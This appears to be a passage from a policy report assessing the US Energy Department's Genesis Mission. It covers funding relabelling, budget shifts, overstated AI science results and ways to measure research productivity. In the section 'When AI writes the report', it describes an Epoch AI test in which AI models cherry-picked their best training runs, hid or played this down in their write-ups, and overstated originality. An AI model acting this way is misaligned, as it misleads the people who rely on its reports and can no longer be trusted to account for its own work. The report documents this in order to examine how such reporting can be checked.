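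Much of the early money was not new either. Genesis began with $320 million in awards and a $294 million call for proposals. According to IFP, most of this came from the department's regular annual funding, including work that the Office of Science was already paying for, or from laboratories' budgets for research they choose themselves. The 2025 budget law did provide some new money, which Zhang reported as $150 million for civilian AI models and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Genesis's combination of new work with existing and previously planned work is therefore well documented.

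This is not necessarily deceptive, since a mission can reasonably start with what its laboratories do well, and coordinating scattered projects may improve them. But if 100 of the mission's 297 projects would have gone ahead without it, an annual report that counted all 297 would wrongly credit Genesis with the discoveries from those 100. The July announcement of more than $5 billion for the mission also raises the question of how much is additional. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's most senior science official told lawmakers on the day of the announcement that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

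The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presented the large number of good proposals as a sign of the country's strength in innovation. But scientists whose usual grants are shrinking would also apply for AI money in large numbers, so the count could reflect either enthusiasm or need.

There is only thin evidence of relabelling in the stronger sense of describing a project as AI when AI contributes little to it. Officials have, however, encouraged scientists to connect their work to the Genesis Mission. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) showed nuclear physicists a slide headed "Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Physics Supports the Genesis Mission". In a May talk, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, Rameika (2026), who heads the department's physics programmes, matched particle physics research to five Genesis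 challenges. Rameika also said the department had asked its science advisers to consider how proposed facilities would "integrate with and support" the mission.

Particle physicists have used machine learning for years, so this matching may be largely accurate. But when an advisory committee has to ask how a new detector supports Genesis, the detector's designers have a reason to emphasise whatever AI it contains.

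Auditors found a similar problem in the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which reported spending $37.7 million in 2006 on studying the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology. GAO checked the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 were not mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. GAO recommended better guidance for agencies on how to classify projects, which suggests that unclear definitions were a bigger problem than dishonesty. GAO found the errors just by reading the project descriptions, and the department could do the same for 297 projects.

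### The "Genesis tax"

The more serious accusation is that the mission takes money from other research. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, said it imposed a "Genesis tax" on the rest of the department's research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that the mission took no money from the Office of Science's programmes because the AI tools apply across all scientific fields (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Gil has also rejected reports that the under secretary's office is diverting research funds.

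Both sides could be describing the same budget. If a physics programme reserves $10 million of its $100 million research budget for Genesis projects, no money leaves physics, as Wright might point out. But physicists whose work has no use for AI then compete for only $90 million, which is Foster's tax. Wright explains why many fields might benefit from the tools, but does not establish that the scientists who lose grants are the ones who gain.

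The worry began in November 2025, when the department created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. Scientists feared that research in these fields would be taken out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences (Cho, 2025, *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research*). Gil told Congress the next month that basic research in quantum science and fusion would stay there (Zhang, 2025). In March 2026 the department merged its particle and nuclear physics programmes. All the physicists *Science* interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* expected Genesis to squeeze their budgets. One of them, Young-Kee Kim, suggested a simpler reason for the merger: the department had lost too many staff to run both programmes. The department's own explanation, quoted in *DOE Reorganizes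 Office of Science* (McKenzie, 2026), was about leadership and stewardship and did not mention Genesis.

The White House's budget request for 2027 is the clearest evidence of a wish to move money. The table's figures come from the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and exclude construction.

| Programme | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
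| Advanced computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | −1% |
| Fusion | 635 | 678 | +7% |
| Basic energy sciences | 2,296 | 2,002 | −13% |
| Nuclear physics | 711 | 591 | −17% |
| Particle physics | 861 | 710 | −17% |
| Biology and environment | 835 | 361 | −57% |

Computing and fusion, which the administration favours, did best. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) quotes the department as writing that, in biology and environment, the request "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission". Environmental research would lose most of its funding, and the remaining modelling would concentrate on "harnessing AI" and working with Genesis, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). The department linked these cuts to the mission, although hostility to climate research was also a stated motive.

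The request would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion and given the new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. The House Science Committee calculated that the total request for all the offices under Gil rose by $116 million. The $1.2 billion would have come from unspent infrastructure money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, so the increase was legally separate from the cut. The effect on priorities would have been much the same as transferring money from the Office of Science to the new office.

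Congress has so far refused the shift in the 2027 request, which is therefore documented only as a proposal. The House committee's bill gives the Office of Science $8.525 billion, more than in 2026, and restores most of the cut to biology and environment.

It is harder to determine whether money moved in 2026. The leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics wrote to Congress about research funding even though their field had just received a record $866 million. Their letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, puts the increase at 5%. The department's figures suggest a cause for their concern that is unrelated to AI. Funding for nuclear physics rose by about $41 million, but construction of a new collider in New York took $45 million more than the year before, which left slightly less for everything else. Over the same year, the advanced computing programme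 gained $80 million. Congress approved both changes, so neither is evidence that the department diverted money.

These totals can't settle the argument, because the alleged tax would operate inside each programme, where officials decide which grants to offer. GAO found that the department's reported funding for 2025 did not fully match what lawmakers had approved, and that money had shifted from wind and solar power to water and geothermal energy. That finding doesn't concern Genesis, but it makes suspicion about Genesis more reasonable.

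The department has also lost some of the people who might have checked its reported progress. In September 2025 it replaced the six advisory committees for its scientific fields with a single committee. According to GAO, the department's office for clean energy demonstrations lost 85% of its staff last year, including everyone who did independent assessments. Wright told the hearing that the department still hears from scientists in its laboratories, universities and companies. These conversations can be useful, but they are not the formal expert review that the National Academies had recommended.

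*FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that House appropriators support the mission but have asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs. The department could also answer Foster by listing, for every project, which budget paid for it, when the department first invited applications, and what that money had funded the year before.

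## How can AI results in science look better than they are?

A project can be new, correctly labelled and honestly reported, and still appear to have achieved more than it has. Its researchers may have counted predictions as discoveries, or compared their model with a slow competing method. In most of the documented cases nobody seems to have set out to mislead, and outsiders found the problem only by checking the data, the code or the project's records.

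### Candidates and discoveries

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI model GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The company's press release was headlined "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning" (quoted in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*).

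GNoME predicts crystals but does not make them. Its neural networks propose arrangements of atoms, and a physics calculation then estimates the energy of each one. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same elements has a lower energy. Each new prediction can therefore mean that others no longer count as stable, and only about 380,000 of GNoME's 2.2 million predictions remained stable once they were compared with one another.

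The calculation also describes matter at absolute zero, while chemists make most inorganic materials at high temperatures. Heat favours disorder, so similar atoms swap places at random. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) objected that GNoME had largely ignored this. They give the example of a predicted compound in which terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate positions, although the two elements are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The result would be an ordinary variant of a known structure.

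Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's database of stable structures, and found a known counterpart for each structure. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up about 11% of the database. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

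Ten entries is a small sample. If a quarter of the database had no known counterpart, a random draw of ten would still miss all such entries about one time in 18. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds. DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper, that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that it had deliberately placed different elements in known structures. This is a reasonable way to search, since chemists find many useful materials by swapping elements. But even 900 confirmed compounds would be less than 0.3% of the database, and most of the rest are untested candidates.

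Experiments have confirmed some of the candidates. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists 17 GNoME structures that had recently appeared in the main database of experimentally determined crystals. Naganuma and Kitagawa made one of the predicted compounds and found that it had the predicted structure (*Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, 2026). The compound stays magnetic up to 1,039 kelvin (about 766 °C) and contains no rare-earth elements, but it loses its magnetisation too easily to replace the rare-earth metals in permanent magnets.

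Individual successes cannot show how often such predictions fail. Finding the failure rate requires attempting every prediction on a list and reporting every result. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* for 34 compounds from three large public databases, although they were not testing GNoME in particular. They melted the elements together and examined what formed.

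| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Predicted structure, or a different ordered structure of the same compound | 8 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure, or another disordered mixture | 11 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Unidentified | 4 |

Three of the eight compounds in the first row were already known. By the strictest count, the 34 predictions produced three new materials. The count could rise a little, because X-rays could not distinguish order from disorder in three of the disordered samples, and a method other than melting might have worked for some of the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that all eight successes were among 11 compounds that passed three simple tests, including a low predicted chance of disorder. That success rate would be excellent, but they calculated it on the same 34 compounds, so it needs testing on others.

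The dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was about what counts as new. Berkeley Lab belongs to the Department of Energy, and A-Lab is the kind of facility that Genesis is meant to connect to its Platform. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, which uses the pattern of scattered X-rays as a fingerprint. In 2023 its researchers reported making 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

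Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of the critique, about two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and chemists had already reported most of the others. Researchers can use a diffraction pattern to tell order from disorder only if they fit both an ordered and a disordered structure to it.

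The A-Lab researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the software's training data. The corrected total is 36 of 57, although Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that it counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

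The same 17 days of work therefore produced 36 compounds by one definition and possibly no new ones by another. The automation was real either way, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, accepts that A-Lab planned and ran the syntheses by itself. That would be useful even if chemists had made every compound before. But an agency that counted all 36 as "new materials" would be reporting a claim that its own laboratory has withdrawn.

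Automatic novelty checks can miss known compounds because databases sometimes still label a compound "theoretical" after chemists have made it. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a project that made nine compounds in 16 attempts, either in the intended structure or in another form. Three were nearly identical to materials that the database already listed as made, and three more resembled known materials that it had mislabelled as theoretical. Di Gianluca and colleagues likewise found the papers describing their three known compounds only when they searched the literature more thoroughly after the experiments.

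### Weak baselines

A claim that AI has made something faster depends on what the AI is compared with. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluid flow, such as air passing over a wing. Engineers normally solve these equations with numerical methods refined over decades. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) had compared their model with a weak baseline.

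Many of these papers ignored that a standard method can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1% of the right answer and one second to get within 5%, while a neural network gets within 5% in half a second. Comparing the network with the 100-second run gives a 200-fold speed-up, but at equal accuracy the network is only twice as fast. Other papers compared their model with a method that specialists would not use for that problem because much faster ones exist.

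McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven of them. Developers had presented two of the models as up to 1,000 times faster than the standard method. In the repeated comparisons, one was about seven times faster and the other was ten times slower. These ten comparisons came mainly from highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so the rate of seven in ten may not hold across the field. The review also stopped in April 2023 and does not cover newer models. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure about a baseline, so by their own criteria the 79% is more likely to be too low than too high.

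Papers also tended to leave out comparisons that the AI lost. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods for these problems, and only seven mentioned its speed relative to those methods anywhere in the text. Of the 76 papers that claimed the AI did better, 61 mentioned speed in the abstract. Even a careful reader of both sets would overestimate the AI.

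McGreivy and Hakim attribute the pattern partly to good intentions, since researchers who look for ways AI can help are less interested in the ways it cannot, and partly to careers that depend on AI being useful. The check that exposed it was simple in principle, with someone who knew the older methods well running the best of them on the same problem. Hakim works at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, another of the Department of Energy's laboratories, so the department already employs people who can run such checks for Genesis.

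### Data leakage

A model can also score well because of data leakage, which occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during training. Suppose a hospital tests an AI diagnosis tool on 100 scans, and 40 of them come from patients whose other scans were in the training data. The tool recognises those patients and gets all 40 scans right. It gets 36 of the other 60 right, or 60%. Its reported accuracy is 76%, but its expected accuracy on new patients is 60%.

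Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding such errors in scientific code, van de Mortel and van Wingen reported in 2025 that 45% of the brain-scan studies in one meta-analysis had used procedures consistent with leakage.

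These figures do not give an error rate for science as a whole, because reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble. The share of faulty papers also varies widely between reviews. One review found errors in 156 of 171 papers that predicted court decisions or other legal outcomes, while another found them in only 18 of 122 brain imaging papers.

Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four such papers. In one, the researchers estimated missing values from the training and test cases together, so the training data contained information about the test cases. In another, the model used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome it was supposed to predict. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors,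 the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by obtaining the code and data and rerunning the analysis, and they write that nobody could have caught them by reading the papers. This is a problem for funding agencies, whose officials mostly rely on reading. They propose that researchers fill in a form explaining why each kind of leakage is absent, but outsiders can verify the answers only if the code and data are available.

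The AI models that Genesis scientists are now adopting make leakage harder to rule out, because developers train them on much of the published literature. A model that "rediscovers" a known catalyst may be reproducing a result from a paper in its training data. A blind test avoids this problem because nobody taking part has seen the answers.

### One fast step in a slow project

According to Zhang, Gil told Congress in December 2025 that AI models give "accelerations of 100x, 1,000x, 10,000x" compared with traditional systems. Gil then warned that an adversary who moved faster would end up 1,000 times better, not 10% better. The accelerations may be accurate for particular calculations, but the warning does not follow from them, because a calculation is rarely a whole project.

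Suppose that developing a new alloy takes 100 weeks, including ten weeks of computer simulation. AI that simulates 1,000 times faster reduces those ten weeks to about 100 minutes. The team still needs the other 90 weeks to make the alloy, test it and correct what went wrong, so the project gets about 10% shorter. If the AI were 10,000 times faster instead, the team would save another hour and a half.

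In general, if a step takes up a share f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project.

| Share of time taken by the step | Step 10× faster | Step 100× faster | Step 1,000× faster | Step 10,000× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
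| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 9.99 |

The share of a project's time that a tool speeds up matters far more than the size of the speed-up. However fast a tool makes some steps, it can't halve a project's length unless those steps took at least half of the time. In the first row, a team could overstate its speed-up a hundredfold with little effect on the project's calculated length.

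The formula assumes that the team does the same work as before, so it can understate what AI offers. With much faster simulation, the alloy team might examine a million compositions instead of a thousand and finish the 90 weeks with a far better alloy. But the extra candidates may just queue for the same furnace. AI that also ran the experiments would raise the share of the work that is sped up, which is the point of connecting robotic laboratories to the Genesis Platform.

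Britain's 100-day drug target also covers one stage of a longer process. If a drug took 12 years to reach patients and preclinical work accounted for four of them, cutting that work to 100 days would reduce the total to about 8.3 years. This would be a large gain, but much smaller than the fall from four years to 100 days suggests. Evaluators can check any such claim by timing the whole project from start to finish and asking what share of it the accelerated step used to take. Gil did not give that share at the hearing.

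### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to settle whether faster research steps lead to more innovation. It described a company laboratory that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. According to a summary on Slashdot, scientists who used the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. The gains appeared to extend from discovery to products. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper.

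In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned parts of the research, and the two economists took the matter to MIT, as the news digest *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs* recounts. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to its *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). MIT asked the site hosting the paper to mark the paper as withdrawn, and said the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing the review's outcome, so it has not publicly explained what was wrong with the data.

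By then the paper had reached policymakers. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, referred to it in a report on 27 March 2025, and the European Central Bank did so on 1 April. Both came out after MIT had begun its review but before it had said anything publicly, so their writers could not have known of the doubts, though they could have seen that the paper had not yet passed peer review.

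One unsound study can distort a summary even when the other evidence is good. Suppose four sound studies found that AI raised research output by 5%, 8%, 10% and 12%, an average of about 9%. Adding a fifth that reported 44% would raise the average to about 16%. Busy officials are also most likely to remember a striking result. Peer reviewers might have missed the problem too, since they normally take the data as given. Someone who knew how such laboratories work exposed it by asking a question.

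### When AI writes the report

Researchers are beginning to have AI agents carry out whole studies, including the write-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how good such write-ups are. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips to invent a better way of refining a language model. Epoch then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

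Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch allowed for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Their write-ups made the results look better than this. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If repeated runs vary by about one point, the best of ten will average 1.5 points above the typical result, even when the new method does nothing. Records of the models' reasoning show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both also presented the methods as more original than they were.

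Newer models did better, although the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, built on that method without acknowledging it. Owen and Bye note that the models are improving exceptionally fast, so the low scores may soon be out of date. Better research ability alone would not make the models report their results more candidly.

The test covered only one research problem, but other evidence also suggests that AI agents need close review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether AI scientists can convey uncertainty.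 Clark, in a newsletter on AI research, quotes their warning that a confident wrong number is worse than an admission of doubt "because nobody downstream can tell the difference".

This matters for Genesis because progress reports rely on the honesty of the people who sign them. An honest scientist could sign a report without knowing that an AI agent had repeated an experiment ten times and reported only the best result. The department used AI to summarise the discussions at its February summit. If it summarises progress reports the same way, any failed runs that a team's AI left out will be missing from the summary too. There is no evidence that this has happened in Genesis, and a model's draft may often be more careful than a tired researcher's.

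Epoch's staff found the problem by reading the models' submissions alongside the logs of the models' work. Software can check every step of an AI-written mathematical proof, but no equivalent exists for a claim that a project is going well. A funder would therefore need the full log, including every run the agent abandoned, and people with time to read it. Spending 20 hours on each of the mission's 297 projects would take about 5,900 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people.

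## Can a doubling of scientific productivity be measured?

Productivity is results divided by effort, so anyone who promises to double it has to say what counts as a result and how to count the effort. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of American R&D by about 2035, but it has settled neither question. When the Genesis Mission began, CSIS noted that scientists and policymakers still had to work out how to define and track research output.

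Even the effort that goes into research is hard to measure. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million a year on 100 scientists, who produce ten useful results. It then halves its staff, spends the $10 million saved on AI computing, and still produces ten results. Results per scientist have doubled, but results per dollar have not changed. If a company donates the computing instead, results per dollar also appear to double, unless the value of the donation is counted as spending.

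The result also depends on whose research is counted, since companies do nearly 70% of American R&D. If each research dollar is equally productive at the start and Genesis doubles the productivity of only the public 30%, national research output would rise by 30%. To double national output without any change in companies' productivity, public research would have to become more than four times as productive.

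### More papers

Papers are the easiest results to count. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints came from three repositories and dated from January 2018 to June 2024. The team built a program to recognise word choices typical of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and assumed that each author adopted the models with their first paper containing such word choices.

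Authors who adopted the models then posted 36% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, for biology, and 60% on SSRN, for the social sciences. It reached 89% among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that easier writing in English accounts for much of the gain.

The method may exaggerate the effect. An author who posts ten papers gives the detection program ten chances to find traces of AI, so prolific authors are more likely to count as adopters. Others may start using a language model when they already have several results to write up. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation. But their data end before more advanced models arrived, and they expect those models to have far larger effects.

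They also found that polished prose is no longer a sign of good work. Among preprints without traces of AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among preprints with such traces, they were less likely to. Expert scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, count 230,322 new submissions to arXiv between January and August 2026, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. Entries in arXiv's mathematics section rose by 33.5%, to about 12% above the level predicted by trends in other sections. The share of mathematics authors with at least ten submissions in those eight months more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.49%.

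Nee and colleagues think the timing of the growth in papers fits the spread of AI, though other changes may have contributed. Some of the growth probably reflects real progress, because software can check a formal proof and AI is most useful where checking is easy. But Nee and colleagues distinguish the number of papers from the value of the knowledge in them. Judging that value takes years, because it depends on whether a result is correct and new, and whether others reuse it.

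The number of papers could double without knowledge doubling. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 contain something that other scientists go on to use. Writing then becomes so easy that the same scientists also write up minor results they would once have left unpublished. They publish 1,000 more papers a year, ten of them useful. Papers per scientist have doubled, while useful results have risen by 10% and are harder to find.

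Extra papers can also make it harder to tell good work from bad. In the model in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, reviewers check as many papers as they have time for and give the rest a quick judgement. The correlation between a paper's score and its true merit is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where q is the share of papers they check and r is the variance of the errors in quick judgements divided by the variance of true merit. If reviewers could once check everything and submissions then double, q falls from 1 to one half. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.89 if r is 1, and to 0.71 if r is 4. AI that reliably checked papers could reverse the decline by adding to the reviewers' capacity.

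Research funders face the same pressure. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, 12 funders in six countries received 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, with increases of 14% to 142% across schemes. The institute attributes a significant part of the growth to AI but accepts there could be other reasons. The European Research Council received 957 proposals for one set of large grants, up 34% after a 30% rise the year before (ERA Portal Austria's *ERC receives 957 proposals for Synergy Grants 2026 call* (2025)).

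Grant applications also look better. Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals for an EU fellowship now score below the quality threshold, down from about 20%. They think this shows that the scores no longer separate good proposals from ordinary ones, but a funder could present it as a rise in the quality of science.

### More citations, fewer topics?

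Citations seem a better measure than paper counts, because other scientists have to find a paper useful enough to mention, but citation counts also rise as more papers are published, since each new paper cites older ones. If 10,000 papers with 40 references each become 20,000 such papers, citations double from 400,000 to 800,000, although nobody has become more influential. The article *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes how this "citation inflation" has complicated a dispute over whether science is becoming less original.

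*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) compares natural scientists who use AI with those who do not. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise the use of AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

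The most productive scientists may be the first to adopt AI, so the difference in output doesn't show that giving AI to every scientist would triple the number of papers and easily beat the Genesis target. Hao and colleagues found that AI users kept their advantage when compared with scientists who had similar early careers, though they say they cannot fully establish cause. Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors before and after adoption and found much smaller gains, of 36% to 60%. The two studies cover different uses of AI, but the gap between their results is a reason to doubt that adoption alone triples anyone's output.

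Hao and colleagues also measured the breadth of research. They used a model that gives each paper 768 coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how wide an area equal samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The typical AI sample covered 4.63% less, and the gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that AI research leads to less continuing discussion.

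The most likely reason is that AI needs data, so scientists who use it work on topics with plenty of data. A rare disease with 40 recorded patients gives a neural network much less to learn from than a common one with 400,000.

The 4.63% warrants caution because it compares two kinds of paper and does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, and adding a small, narrow group to a field shrinks the field only if scientists abandon other topics to join it. Papers that use AI also share technical vocabulary, which may place them closer together on the map than their subjects are. Hao and colleagues add that crowding can help, because scientists who work on the same problem can check and extend one another's results.

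Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, analysed 227 million works and separated those that used AI as a research method from those that only mentioned it. They too found AI research concentrated in fewer topics. It received more citations than they thought warranted, and journals retracted it more often, except in some physical sciences and engineering fields. A programme that judged AI research by citations alone would miss the higher retraction rate.

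*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million papers and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. That difference is large, since only a tenth of all papers can rank that high, but it depends partly on citations, which the study combined with novelty to measure creativity. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best at joining ideas from different areas. Papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new terms, which the study took as a sign of new concepts.

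*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports Hill and Stein's finding that, after the release of AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins with known structures. The paper also presents a model in which moderately capable AI keeps scientists on familiar work by making it easier, while highly capable AI draws them towards new problems. If the model is right, evidence from older tools could mislead governments about the effects of newer ones.

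Grant proposals show signs of narrowing. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined proposals to the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. They used 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 published awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). When the same scientist relied more on a language model, the proposal tended to be more similar to projects the agency had recently funded. Among awards, moving from low to high use was associated with a fall of four or five points on a 100-point scale of distinctiveness.

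Qian and colleagues tested whether style alone explained this by having a language model rewrite older abstracts. The rewritten versions scored almost the same as the originals, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more alike. At NIH, heavier use of AI was also associated with a higher chance of funding and about 5% more papers, but not with a significant increase in highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, it had no detectable association with either funding or papers. These are correlations, and they cover only the first year or two after each award.

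### Economic growth per researcher

Economists have tried to avoid counting papers by measuring what research does for the economy. The standard reference is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Their measure is

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

For a whole economy, the growth rate is the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by extra workers, machines and buildings. For a single technology, it is the rate at which performance improves, such as growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains this as the number of scientists the money could hire if none of it went on equipment. A laboratory that spends $10 million when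 the wage is $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs 40 people and a supercomputer.

According to the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed level or slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Nintil, a blog that covers research policy, mentions a later study that found the same pattern among companies in Germany and China.

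Over the whole period, American research productivity fell by about 5.3% a year, which halves it every 13 years. Doubling it in ten years would require growth of about 6.9% a year. The two rates are

- falling by half in 13 years: −ln 2 / 13 = −0.053
- doubling in 10 years: ln 2 / 10 = +0.069

where ln 2, about 0.693, is the natural logarithm of 2. The goal therefore implies a swing of about 12 percentage points a year. In other words, Genesis would have to stop a decline that has lasted since the 1930s and then produce an even faster rise.

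The table shows three scenarios for an economy whose total factor productivity now grows by 1% a year. Research effort either stays constant or keeps growing at its historical 4.3% a year.

| Research productivity, 2025–35 | Level in 2035 (2025 = 100) | Growth in 2035, constant effort | Growth in 2035, rising effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 5.3% a year | 59 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Stays level | 100 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
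| Rises 6.9% a year | 200 | 2.0% | 3.1% |

A country that met the goal would have research productivity 3.4 times as high as if the old trend had continued. Stopping the decline would be a big achievement, leaving productivity 70% higher than on the old trend, but an official comparing 2035 with 2025 would record no change. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), who are fairly optimistic about AI, say in *AI in Science* that a rise in long-term growth from 2% to 4% would be transformational. On Bloom and colleagues' measure, meeting the Genesis goal would also double growth if research effort stayed the same.

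### Why 2035 is too soon for the growth figures

Growth in 2035 would match the table only if research affected the economy at once, as Bloom and colleagues assume. Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that this is unrealistic, because someone has to turn a finding into a product and others have to adopt it. Economists commonly model the effects of farm research as spread over 35 or 50 years. For research in general, Alston and Pardey cite a middle estimate of 6.5 years for the average delay.

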